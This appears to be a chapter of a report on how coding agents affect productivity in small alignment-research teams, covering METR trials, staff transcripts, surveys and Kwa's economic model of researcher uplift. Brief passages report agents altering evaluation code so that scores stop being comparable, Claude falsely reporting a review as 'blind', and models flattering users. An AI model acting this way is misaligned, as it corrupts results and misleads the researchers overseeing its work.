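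One remedy is a package guide, a document that tells agents about the mistakes that agents make. An agent can produce most of it by reading the documentation, attempting a series of realistic tasks, and recording each misunderstanding alongside working code. A fresh agent then attempts similar tasks using only the guide, and its mistakes go into the next version. A simpler option is to pack a whole library into one large text file, but this fills the model's limited context window with material it doesn't need.

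A sandbox goes further by giving the agent a complete experimental set-up in which it may change only certain files. A team comparing ways to train a feature-finding tool, for example, could let the agent rewrite the training method while the data and the evaluation stay fixed. Without such limits, an agent that isn't trying to cheat sometimes still changes the evaluation code, perhaps to fix an error about mismatched sizes, and the scores stop being comparable without any warning. Building a good sandbox might take someone who knows the packages a day, which is easier to justify for a long series of experiments than for a single one.

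Teams can also write down how they want research done. A reader of *How I Think About My Research Process*, a series of posts by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, condensed its advice into standing instructions for a coding agent and published them, but had not yet tested how much they helped. Goodfire warns against building too much specifically for agents, because clear code, good documentation and onboarding material help both people and agents, and a team should have them anyway.

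Sharing set-up work matters more to small teams because the work is about the same for three people as for thirty. If twenty teams each need the same one-week set-up, they spend twenty weeks in total building it separately, but perhaps two or three building and maintaining it together. Laboratories sometimes contribute too. In August 2026 Anthropic released the software its automated alignment researchers work in, so that others could build on it. The code is free, but a small team still has to pay for the models and processors it runs on.

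### Should newcomers write their own code?

Much alignment research outside the laboratories is done by people who are still learning how to do it. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises participants in a 30-hour research sprint to delegate all of their coding. (To vibe-code is to have a model write the code without reading it closely.) BlueDot argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research. It recommends that participants practise choosing experiments and revising their expectations when the results surprise them, which they only get better at through many repetitions. Delegating the coding also leaves them more time to write up their work, which is how they get feedback and find their next opportunity.

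The objection to handing off experiments is that people learn to judge results partly by building the experiments themselves. A researcher who has spent an afternoon tracking down a mislabelled dataset will suspect the labels the next time a score looks too good, while someone who has only received finished graphs may not know to check them.

Nanda, who has mentored many new interpretability researchers, takes a position between the two. When Hughes and Perez's guide appeared, he strongly agreed that researchers need model-assisted coding. In the comments, he described rambling at his laptop about which experiments he wanted while speech-recognition software, Claude and Cursor turned his words into code. Interpretability suits this style because an experiment often takes minutes or seconds. But in September 2025 he advised newcomers to limit their use of these tools while they are learning.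 He suggested that they first try to write the code themselves when they meet a new library, and that they work through tutorials with a chat model as a tutor, without pasting in its code.

For research itself, he thought that anyone who didn't make language models a core part of their coding was making a mistake. He preferred Cursor to Claude Code because it made the code easier to read, and would have used Claude Code mainly for first drafts and throwaway work. If an agent had written a project's key experiments, he recommended rewriting them by hand before publishing. To get honest criticism from models that tend to flatter, he suggested telling them that somebody else did the work. He expected all this to go out of date quickly, and the part about Claude Code probably has, since the MATS fellow was using it for all coding a few months later.

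In response to worries about correctness, BlueDot Impact says participants can ask the model to summarise its code and keep asking questions until they are confident. This check is weaker than it sounds, because if the model misunderstood the experiment, its summary can repeat the misunderstanding. The MATS fellow often asked Claude to have other agents review two datasets "blind", without knowing which behaviour to look for. Claude frequently left the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review was blind. Checking the file names would have revealed the mistake, but asking Claude for a summary would not, because it would have repeated the false claim.

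A better reply to the objection is that people can practise reading the training data, predicting results and thinking of other explanations without writing the code, and someone who runs ten experiments gets more practice than someone who runs two. The MATS fellow, for example, had never used a graphics processor before the programme but could describe Claude's scientific failings in detail by the end. However, the fellow had experienced mentors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who went through the experiments for nearly an hour every week and sometimes showed that a whole day's work had been doomed from the start. People on a 30-hour sprint are unlikely to get that much correction, so they may need to write more of the code themselves.

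MATS still selects for both research taste and technical implementation. In the September 2026 round, applicants to its empirical track who passed the first stage took one or two standardised assessments of these skills.

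## How much time and value the tools add

The gains reported so far, such as the two hours haewonc reported saving on one analysis, are mostly researchers' impressions of their own work. Since 2025 METR has tried to measure them more systematically, first with open-source programmers and later with its own staff. Its results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold saving. Some of the difference comes from better models, but much of it comes from the studies measuring different things.

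### Speed, value and research output

Speed uplift is how many times longer a person's completed tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable the person's total output is with AI than without it.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week having an agent build an interactive dashboard for browsing model replies. Building it by hand would have taken 80 hours, 20 times as long. The researcher spends the other 36 hours on work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 116 hours, so the speed uplift is 116/40, or 2.9. But if nobody ever needs the dashboard, only 36 of the 40 hours went into useful work, so the value uplift is 0.9.

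Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output across coding and all other work. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, uses economic models to try to infer it from how much code people produce. Researcher uplift is usually close to value uplift, but value depends on what the team wants. If the unused dashboard impresses a funder who then renews the team's grant, the week's value uplift could be well above 1, but the researcher uplift would still be 0.9 because the dashboard added nothing to the research.

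METR (2026) also defines uplift on old tasks, which is how much faster a person could now do a typical pre-AI day's work. If people divide their time sensibly, this is the lowest of METR's measures, followed by value uplift and then speed uplift. METR illustrates this with a software engineer who has eight hours a day to write documents and code changes. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so a lot of one is little use without the other. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, and the best plan is four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, each takes one hour, and the best plan is four of each.

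| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours before AI, 4.8 hours with it | 1.67 |
| Value | √(4 × 4) = 4 with AI, √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 before | 2.24 |
| Speed | 24 hours by hand, 8 hours with AI | 3 |

The old-task figure is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The speed figure is too high because the engineer would never have spent 20 hours writing four code changes by hand. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering. The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. The researcher with the dashboard misjudged its value, so value uplift could fall below 1 even though AI slowed nothing down that week.

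METR calls work like this a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds far less value than you would expect from the time saved. Kwa's examples from METR are a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web interface for watching long agent runs, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

Such work may still have value. If the researcher had been right to build the dashboard, it would have been worth at least four hours of ordinary work, or a twentieth of what 80 hours of hand coding usually produces. Reworking the statistics might also have revealed a mistake, so it was probably worth something, though less than 20 hours of extra research.

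### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure time saved is to decide at random whether a person may use AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. They then completed 246 of these tasks, which took two hours on average. When they were allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had listed the tasks in advance, AI could not make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a task into more pieces.

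The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The measured speed uplift was therefore 0.84, and the perceived uplift was 1.25. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but some of their time went to writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The projects were unusually hard for an AI to help with because they averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten, and the programmers already knew the projects very well.

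Alignment researchers more often write a few hundred lines for a new experiment, perhaps with an unfamiliar library, and need the code to work for only a few weeks. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects, so even in 2025 the 19% slowdown was a poor guide to alignment work. It is also out of date as a measure of the tools, since researchers now use much better models. The study's finding about perception is still relevant. Programmers who had just spent many hours working with AI could not tell whether it had made them faster or slower.

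METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

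METR (2026) considers these figures very weak evidence because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they feared they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out even one task can hide a large saving. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial shows no saving. The actual bias was probably smaller, since only a minority of people and tasks were missing, but they were the ones most likely to show a large effect.

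METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Other problems appeared after tasks had been randomly assigned. One programmer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Those who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long either job had taken. METR concluded that the true time saving was probably larger than it had estimated. Randomising by person instead of by task would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would probably deter more people who rely on AI.

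Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing organisations that adopted the tools at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The data cover far more people than any trial, and nobody had to give up AI to provide them. However, commercial software firms have formal reviews that a two-person research project may not, and their output is not research.

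Another solution is to give everybody AI and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

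This is much closer to a small alignment team's work than maintaining a large public library is. Everyone had the same job, so nobody could choose tasks to suit the tool. However, the 1.8 is the gain from one model to another, and the gain over working without AI could be far larger. The job also suits agents unusually well because they can time the script after each change, so the newer model might help less with work that is harder to score.

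Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly selected researchers access to Claude Code, which should come closer to measuring the tool's whole effect on research. The participants are quantitative social scientists, whose work also involves a lot of data analysis. A survey of 1,260 of them in early 2026 provides the baseline, and Anthropic says it will publish the experimental results later.

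### What the work of METR's own staff shows

METR is larger than a typical small alignment team, but its technical staff do similar work outside the AI labs. To avoid the cost of another trial, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of these staff produced in January 2026. A transcript records a session, including the person's messages and the agent's actions.

METR estimated how long people had spent working with the agent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they had typed a message. Each window counted as ten minutes, even if the person wrote to several agents in it. GPT-4o then summarised the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. METR told GPT-5 to exclude failed or abandoned requests, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

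The speed uplift on the assisted tasks is the estimated time by hand divided by the time with AI. Allowing for day-to-day variation, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The median uplift among the seven people was 3.9.

| Staff member | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code | Active days | Speed uplift on assisted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6 |
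| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

Most of the largest numbers come from A, a very unusual user who often had more than ten terminal windows open and switched frequently between projects. He wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the work, so an agent could sometimes continue alone for one to three hours or more while he started others. People who ran more agents at once generally had higher factors, but there were only seven people and they chose their own ways of working, so we can't conclude that the extra agents caused the saving. A may also have had more work that was easy to delegate.

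METR's automatic judge counts a request as successful if the user moves on without complaining, so an experiment with an unnoticed flaw counts as time saved. The case of the MATS fellow from the previous section, who ran four experiments at once and found critical flaws in all of them, is a reason to be cautious about this measure.

The ten-minute windows also add some error. If a researcher reads an agent's results for half an hour without typing, that time does not count, and the saving looks too large. Counting ten minutes for someone who types one quick message and goes to lunch makes the saving look too small. For research, the missing reading time is probably the bigger concern, since much of the work left to the researcher is reading.

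METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones and correlated with them fairly closely, but most were longer. Several staff members also estimated how much time they had saved over a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, programmers overestimated their savings. METR staff knew about that trial, which may have made their estimates more cautious. They also specialise in their own tasks and would do them faster than the general "experienced engineer" on whom the judge based its estimates.

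For these reasons METR treats the speedup factors as a soft upper bound on the seven people's productivity gains. Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done by hand, are a large part of the problem. In the most extreme session, with an estimated speedup of 196 times, a person typed two messages and got an evaluation of 23 knowledge-graph tools that would have taken about 13 hours by hand. It is unlikely that anyone would have spent that long on it. In a sample of eight code contributions from one staff member, about three and a half would not have existed without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the sample's estimated time by hand.

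The other main problem is that the transcripts leave out everything people did without Claude Code. A rough calculation shows how much the two problems together could matter. Suppose someone has a speed uplift of 4 on assisted tasks, but 47% of the time the tasks would take by hand is for extra work that is worth nothing. The useful speedup is then about 2.1. If this person also spends half of an eight-hour day on meetings and other work that AI doesn't affect, the uplift for the whole day is about 1.6. The extra work is surely worth something, so 1.6 is too low in that respect, but the calculation shows that a fourfold saving in the transcripts is compatible with a modest gain in value.

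METR calls the bound soft because total uplift could exceed the estimate from the transcripts if someone gained even more from AI on work outside Claude Code, such as drafting a paper with a chat model. METR thought this was unlikely for its seven staff.

### What technical workers report

A transcript can show that an agent built a dashboard quickly but not whether the dashboard was any use. For that, someone has to ask the person. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about value in three ways:

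- how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

The median answers implied a value uplift of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, while the median speed uplift was 3. METR had predicted that the speed uplift would be larger, but was surprised that the gap was not wider, because it had expected more people to spend time on extra tasks that the tools make quick.

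The answers were only moderately consistent. Someone who would have produced half as much without AI should also say that last month's work would have taken two months without it, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. Many respondents seem to have had no firm figure in mind and to have given different ones depending on how they were asked. A team that wants to track its own uplift should therefore ask the same question in the same words each time.

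For one question, METR also asked about other years. The median respondent put value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the 1.25 speedup that programmers in the first trial believed they had gained when they had become slower. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3 could still be right for them. But people may just tend to report a comfortable gain, and we can't tell from the survey how much of the later rise is real.

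METR's own employees reported the lowest value uplift of any group it examined. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff may give more accurate answers because they know how badly people misjudged their productivity in the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for that result and now underestimate the uplift. They may also do different kinds of work from the other respondents, or be less free to switch to the kinds of task where AI adds the most value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but says this is mostly intuition.

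Three of the four explanations suggest that a small alignment team should expect a value uplift below the survey's median. If METR's staff are better calibrated, everyone else's answers are too high. If their work is less suited to AI, or they have less freedom to change it, the same is probably true of other people who do alignment research. A small alignment team should expect to match the median only if METR's staff are too pessimistic. The most reasonable guess for such a team in early 2026 was therefore a value uplift somewhat below 2, though this rests on one organisation's answers to a survey.

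METR also looked closely at the seven people who had reported a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions, and could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of them. It examined public work that two of them had done with AI and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts did not fit what it thought agents could do. A fifth person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

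The sample may be unrepresentative. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR recommends that future surveys also ask managers, who may judge a worker's output less generously than the worker does. In a small alignment team, a mentor who sees several fellows' results each week could judge their output instead.

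The survey and the transcripts at least agree roughly on speed. The transcripts' middle factor of 3.9 should be higher than the survey's median of 3, because it covers only tasks done with Claude Code, while the survey figure covers all of a person's work. The two are not fully independent checks, since both depend on a person's or a language model's guess about how long the work would have taken by hand.

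### Knowledge of the subject and skill at coding

These averages hide large differences between people. To look for the reasons, Anthropic had a model read each transcript in its large study of Claude Code sessions and rate the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Expertise here means knowledge of the particular subject, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert on a Python script for reconciling accounts. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner.

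Under Anthropic's strictest measure, a session succeeded only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job.

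Working as a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met the strict standard 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers. This may be because directing an agent resembles managing people, or it may only be because managers are more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

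Experts also got more work from each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. But most of that difference seems to come from the kinds of sessions experts have. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work and several other factors, each step up the five-point scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output.

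The method is somewhat circular because expertise and success were both judged from the same transcript, and a person whose session is going well may look more knowledgeable than one who is stuck. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code. Its finding that expertise predicts success is probably right, because it appears consistently across different measures, but teaching a novice more about a subject might not raise their success rate as much as the finding suggests.

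The finding is encouraging for small teams of alignment specialists because it suggests that people who understand their experiment but are mediocre programmers can get most of what a professional engineer would get from an agent. In 2021 such a team might have had to hire an engineer before it could start, so agents make it easier to take on projects. They do less to help the team catch up with a laboratory, because the laboratory's alignment researchers also know the subject.

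Most of the benefit of expertise also comes early, between novice and intermediate. This implies that a fellow with a working knowledge of the field can direct an agent almost as successfully as someone with ten years' experience. In research, that probably understates what the veteran adds. Suppose an agent launches the sweep from the previous section, in which the training sets with more ordinary conversation also contain less insecure code. The scripts run, the tests pass and the user is pleased, so the session would count as a success by Anthropic's strictest standard. A veteran would be more likely to notice that the comparison was confounded before paying for the runs, but the measure would not reflect that.

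## Why faster coding does not speed research equally

Much of the work in a research project, such as noticing a confounded comparison, involves no coding, so an agent that writes code faster does not speed it up. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour project on code and the other 20 on reading, planning, interpreting results and writing. If agents make the coding eight times faster and change nothing else, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole project takes 22.5 hours, which is only 1.78 times faster.

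If coding is a share β of the work and becomes *g* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − β + β/*g*) times faster. If coding is half the work, even instant coding would only double the overall speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company has already run into this limit, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck once staff were producing more code.

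This calculation holds the project fixed, so it gives what METR calls uplift on old tasks, which is a lower bound for someone who divides their time sensibly. A researcher who saves 17.5 hours can use them for extra controls or a wider sweep that nobody would have coded by hand, which has some value.

### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the research

In July 2026 Kwa proposed a model that allows for this extra work. It starts from Anthropic's published figure that its engineers merged, on average, eight times as much code per day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been 2.5 times the 2024 level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain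 in productivity.

To work out what such a rise implies for research, Kwa used a production function, an equation that relates the inputs of some activity to its output. In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, research output is

*Y* = *C*^β × *R*^(1 − β)

where *C* is the amount of code a researcher produces, *R* is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. Suppose AI multiplies *C* by *M* and leaves *R* as it was. Dividing the new output by the old one cancels *R*, and the researcher uplift is

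*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, this is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it.

The result is higher than 1.78 because the researcher keeps coding for 20 hours a week and writes eight times as much code, instead of stopping at the old amount. Each additional line adds less, so research output rises by only 41% with each of the three doublings that make up the eightfold increase.

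How much extra code helps depends on whether it can replace other work, such as thinking. Code and thinking are substitutes if a team can test all 20 versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. If a second sweep is useless until somebody has understood the first, they are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1. In the general case,

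*U* = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

where *g* is again how many times faster an hour of coding has become. Kwa solved these equations for *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, assuming that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done.

| σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
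| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the two are complements, researchers shift time out of coding, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speedup per hour, which also frees a lot of time for everything else. If they are substitutes, researchers shift time into coding, and a modest speedup is enough. These effects cancel partly by coincidence, because they do so only when *M*, the multiple by which code output grows, is close to *e*², about 7.4. For a team that writes three times as much code as before, the uplift falls from 1.88 to 1.59 as σ rises from 0.5 to 2.

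A small team is more likely to know how much faster an agent does a given coding job, but this is a much worse starting point because the resulting uplift depends heavily on σ. If that speedup, *g*, is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is 2.2 when σ is 0.5 and 4.5 when σ is 2. When σ is 0, extra code is worthless without matching work of other kinds, and the uplift is 1.78, the same as for the fixed project. Kwa therefore prefers to start from the amount of code.

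A speedup measured on delegated jobs is also too high for coding as a whole, because people delegate the jobs that AI does well. METR makes a similar criticism of Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The two researchers found that Claude cut the time for the tasks people brought to it by 80%, and applied that saving to the whole 11% of work in which people regularly use it. The tasks in that 11% that people didn't bring to Claude probably sped up by less.

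### Why the true figure may be lower

Agents may write longer code for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift from 2.83 to about 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models do not seem much wordier. A small team's line count might well be more inflated than Anthropic's, since people rarely tidy up scripts they will delete in a month.

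Some of the new code, written for the Cadillac tasks described in the previous section, is also barely useful. Kwa says it could be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Agents help more with throwaway scripts than with code that an expensive run depends on. When Kwa modelled this, he assumed that if low-stakes code became eight times faster to write, high-stakes code would become only twice as fast. The uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66 for the mixes of the two that he considered plausible.

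The weakest assumption is that researchers allocate their time well. Kwa's inference depends on it, because he reasons that researchers would not produce eight times as much code unless the code were worth producing. He concedes that they may write more code than they should because it is convenient or because working with agents is fun, and he expects this to get worse as the tools improve. Someone who already believes that code is no substitute for thinking can conclude from the same eightfold rise that people are wasting their time.

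Kwa thinks researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. It would be higher if AI also helped with other work. For example, a 1.3 times speedup on everything besides code would raise an uplift estimate of 2.83 to 3.22. His colleague Nate Rush also finds 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. Rush notes that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. For a team that spends half its time coding, this method can't give an estimate much more precise than 1.6 to 2.8.

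### Experiments also need processors

A researcher who works 2.83 times faster still has to wait for the same processors. To get from researcher uplift to the pace of research, Kwa borrows an approximation from Ryan Greenblatt, who sets it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means how fast the researchers work, and compute means experiment compute. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. If labour rises by a factor of 2.83 and compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. This is close to the 1.78 for the fixed project only by coincidence. To double the pace without more compute, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

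Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. The approximation also describes AI research and development, mainly the search for better algorithms, and nobody has fitted it to alignment work. The right exponent surely differs between projects. An experiment that sends a few hundred short questions to a model over an API needs hardly any experiment compute, so nearly all of the researcher's extra speed should carry over to the research. Less of it will carry over for a team that has to fine-tune a large model 56 times.

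### Who gains more from the same tools

A team gains much more from agents if coding used to take a large share β of its working time. Suppose two hypothetical teams each write eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take 70% of the first team's time and 30% of the second's, their uplifts are 8^0.7, or about 4.3, and 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

If the 70% team is a small alignment team and the 30% team is a laboratory group that used to produce ten times as much, the laboratory group now produces only about 4.4 times as much. If the laboratory group is the 70% team and the alignment team is the 30% team, the laboratory group produces about 23 times as much.

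A small team could well spend a larger share of its hours on code (β) than a laboratory group, because its researchers write everything themselves, from the data loading to the graphs, while a laboratory's alignment researchers start from internal tools that somebody else maintains. But a laboratory group may include research engineers, who spend most of their day on code and whose hours also count towards the group's β. A group of three scientists and seven engineers could easily have a β of 70%, and three people at a nonprofit who mostly work on concepts could have one of 30%.

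Another problem with using β to find out who needs help is that it measures the coding people did before AI, not the coding they would have liked to do. A team that avoided experiments because it couldn't build them might have spent 10% of its time on code, so the formula gives it an uplift of 1.2. But agents may let that team run its first serious experiment, which is a threshold gain that the formula doesn't capture.

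Compute can also undo the small team's advantage. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra processors, the small team's uplift of 4.3 speeds up its research by a factor of 2.2, and the laboratory group's uplift of 1.9 speeds up its research by 1.4. If the laboratory group's experiment compute then triples, which is how fast Kwa says compute is growing each year, its pace rises by a further factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64. Its total gain is then 2.3, so one year's growth in compute is enough to put it ahead of the small team. However, alignment groups may not get their share of a company's new processors.

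### An estimate that shrank

Braun, an interpretability researcher, provides a rough test of this reasoning, having cut a forecast speedup from 3 to 5 times to 1.5 to 2 times after moving from toy models to real ones. Braun published *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* in June 2025 while working on parameter decomposition, a method that tries to split a trained network's weights into simpler, understandable parts.

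On toy models, each round of sweeps took less than an hour, and Braun expected 6 to 12 months of tooling improvements to produce the whole gain, without better AI models. On real models, jobs took more than three hours, so the researchers had to think hard beforehand about which variants were worth running.

A made-up example shows why the estimate had to fall. Suppose a round on toy models took one hour to run and four hours of setup and reading graphs, and agents cut those four hours to half an hour. The round would drop from 5 hours to 1.5, making it 3.3 times faster. Now suppose a round on a real model takes three hours to run, the same four hours of setup and reading graphs, and two more hours for the researchers to think. Agents would still save 3.5 hours, but the round would only drop from 9 hours to 5.5, making it 1.6 times faster.

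Both of Braun's figures were guesses about tools that did not exist yet, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures are weak evidence about the size of the gain. They are better evidence about its direction, because Braun judged the same agenda both times, only two months apart. One reader who replied to the post agreed that researchers waste a ridiculous amount of time on stupid work but did not think it was easy to automate. The reader had already tuned their set-up for quick feedback and expected to gain more from building better infrastructure than from handing work to agents.

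β depends on the stage of a project as much as on the team. A team that measures its uplift on toy models and plans the rest of its grant around that number will probably run late.

### Questions and judgement

Africa sorts alignment research into four categories to try to identify what limits a team when coding no longer does. He looks at how much effort it takes to check the output, how well specified the task is, how quick the feedback is, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it draws on.

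| Category | Examples in alignment research | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Running a set of tests on a new model; building a published method | Almost full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery; working out what a feature in a network represents | Steady progress, with no wall in sight |
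| C. Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI as a sparring partner, and no sudden jump within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Help at the margins; probably the last to be automated |

All four kinds of work appear in the two fellows' invented experiment. Writing the sweep is category A. Finding a new way to measure whether conversations protect a model is category B, defining what counts as a deceptive answer is category C, and deciding that the question is worth a week of their fellowship is category D.

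Africa thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck in category C, so he treats code and formalisation as strong complements, in Kwa's terms. He admits that the evidence on formalisation is thin, and he knew of no good benchmark for it. His evidence for category D is mostly that people who expect experimental work to become automated have not claimed the same for setting research agendas.

Doubling the speed of formalisation, which Africa calls modest, would matter a lot to some teams. If all the non-coding work of the hypothetical 30% team became twice as fast, Kwa's formula would give it an extra factor of 2^0.7, or 1.6, nearly as much as the 1.9 it got from writing eight times as much code. The real effect would be smaller, because Africa's estimate covers only formalisation. Even so, a team like this should probably spend as much effort on using AI to sharpen its questions as on coding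 agents.

Africa wants organisations to look for people who can build tools around the agents, are unusually good at directing them, or have managed people and thought about how groups of workers fit together. He does not want them to hire mainly for category A. He wants grants to go to categories B and C, while his own team concentrates on C and D. He also suggests, with low confidence, hiring many more researchers with good taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth trying.

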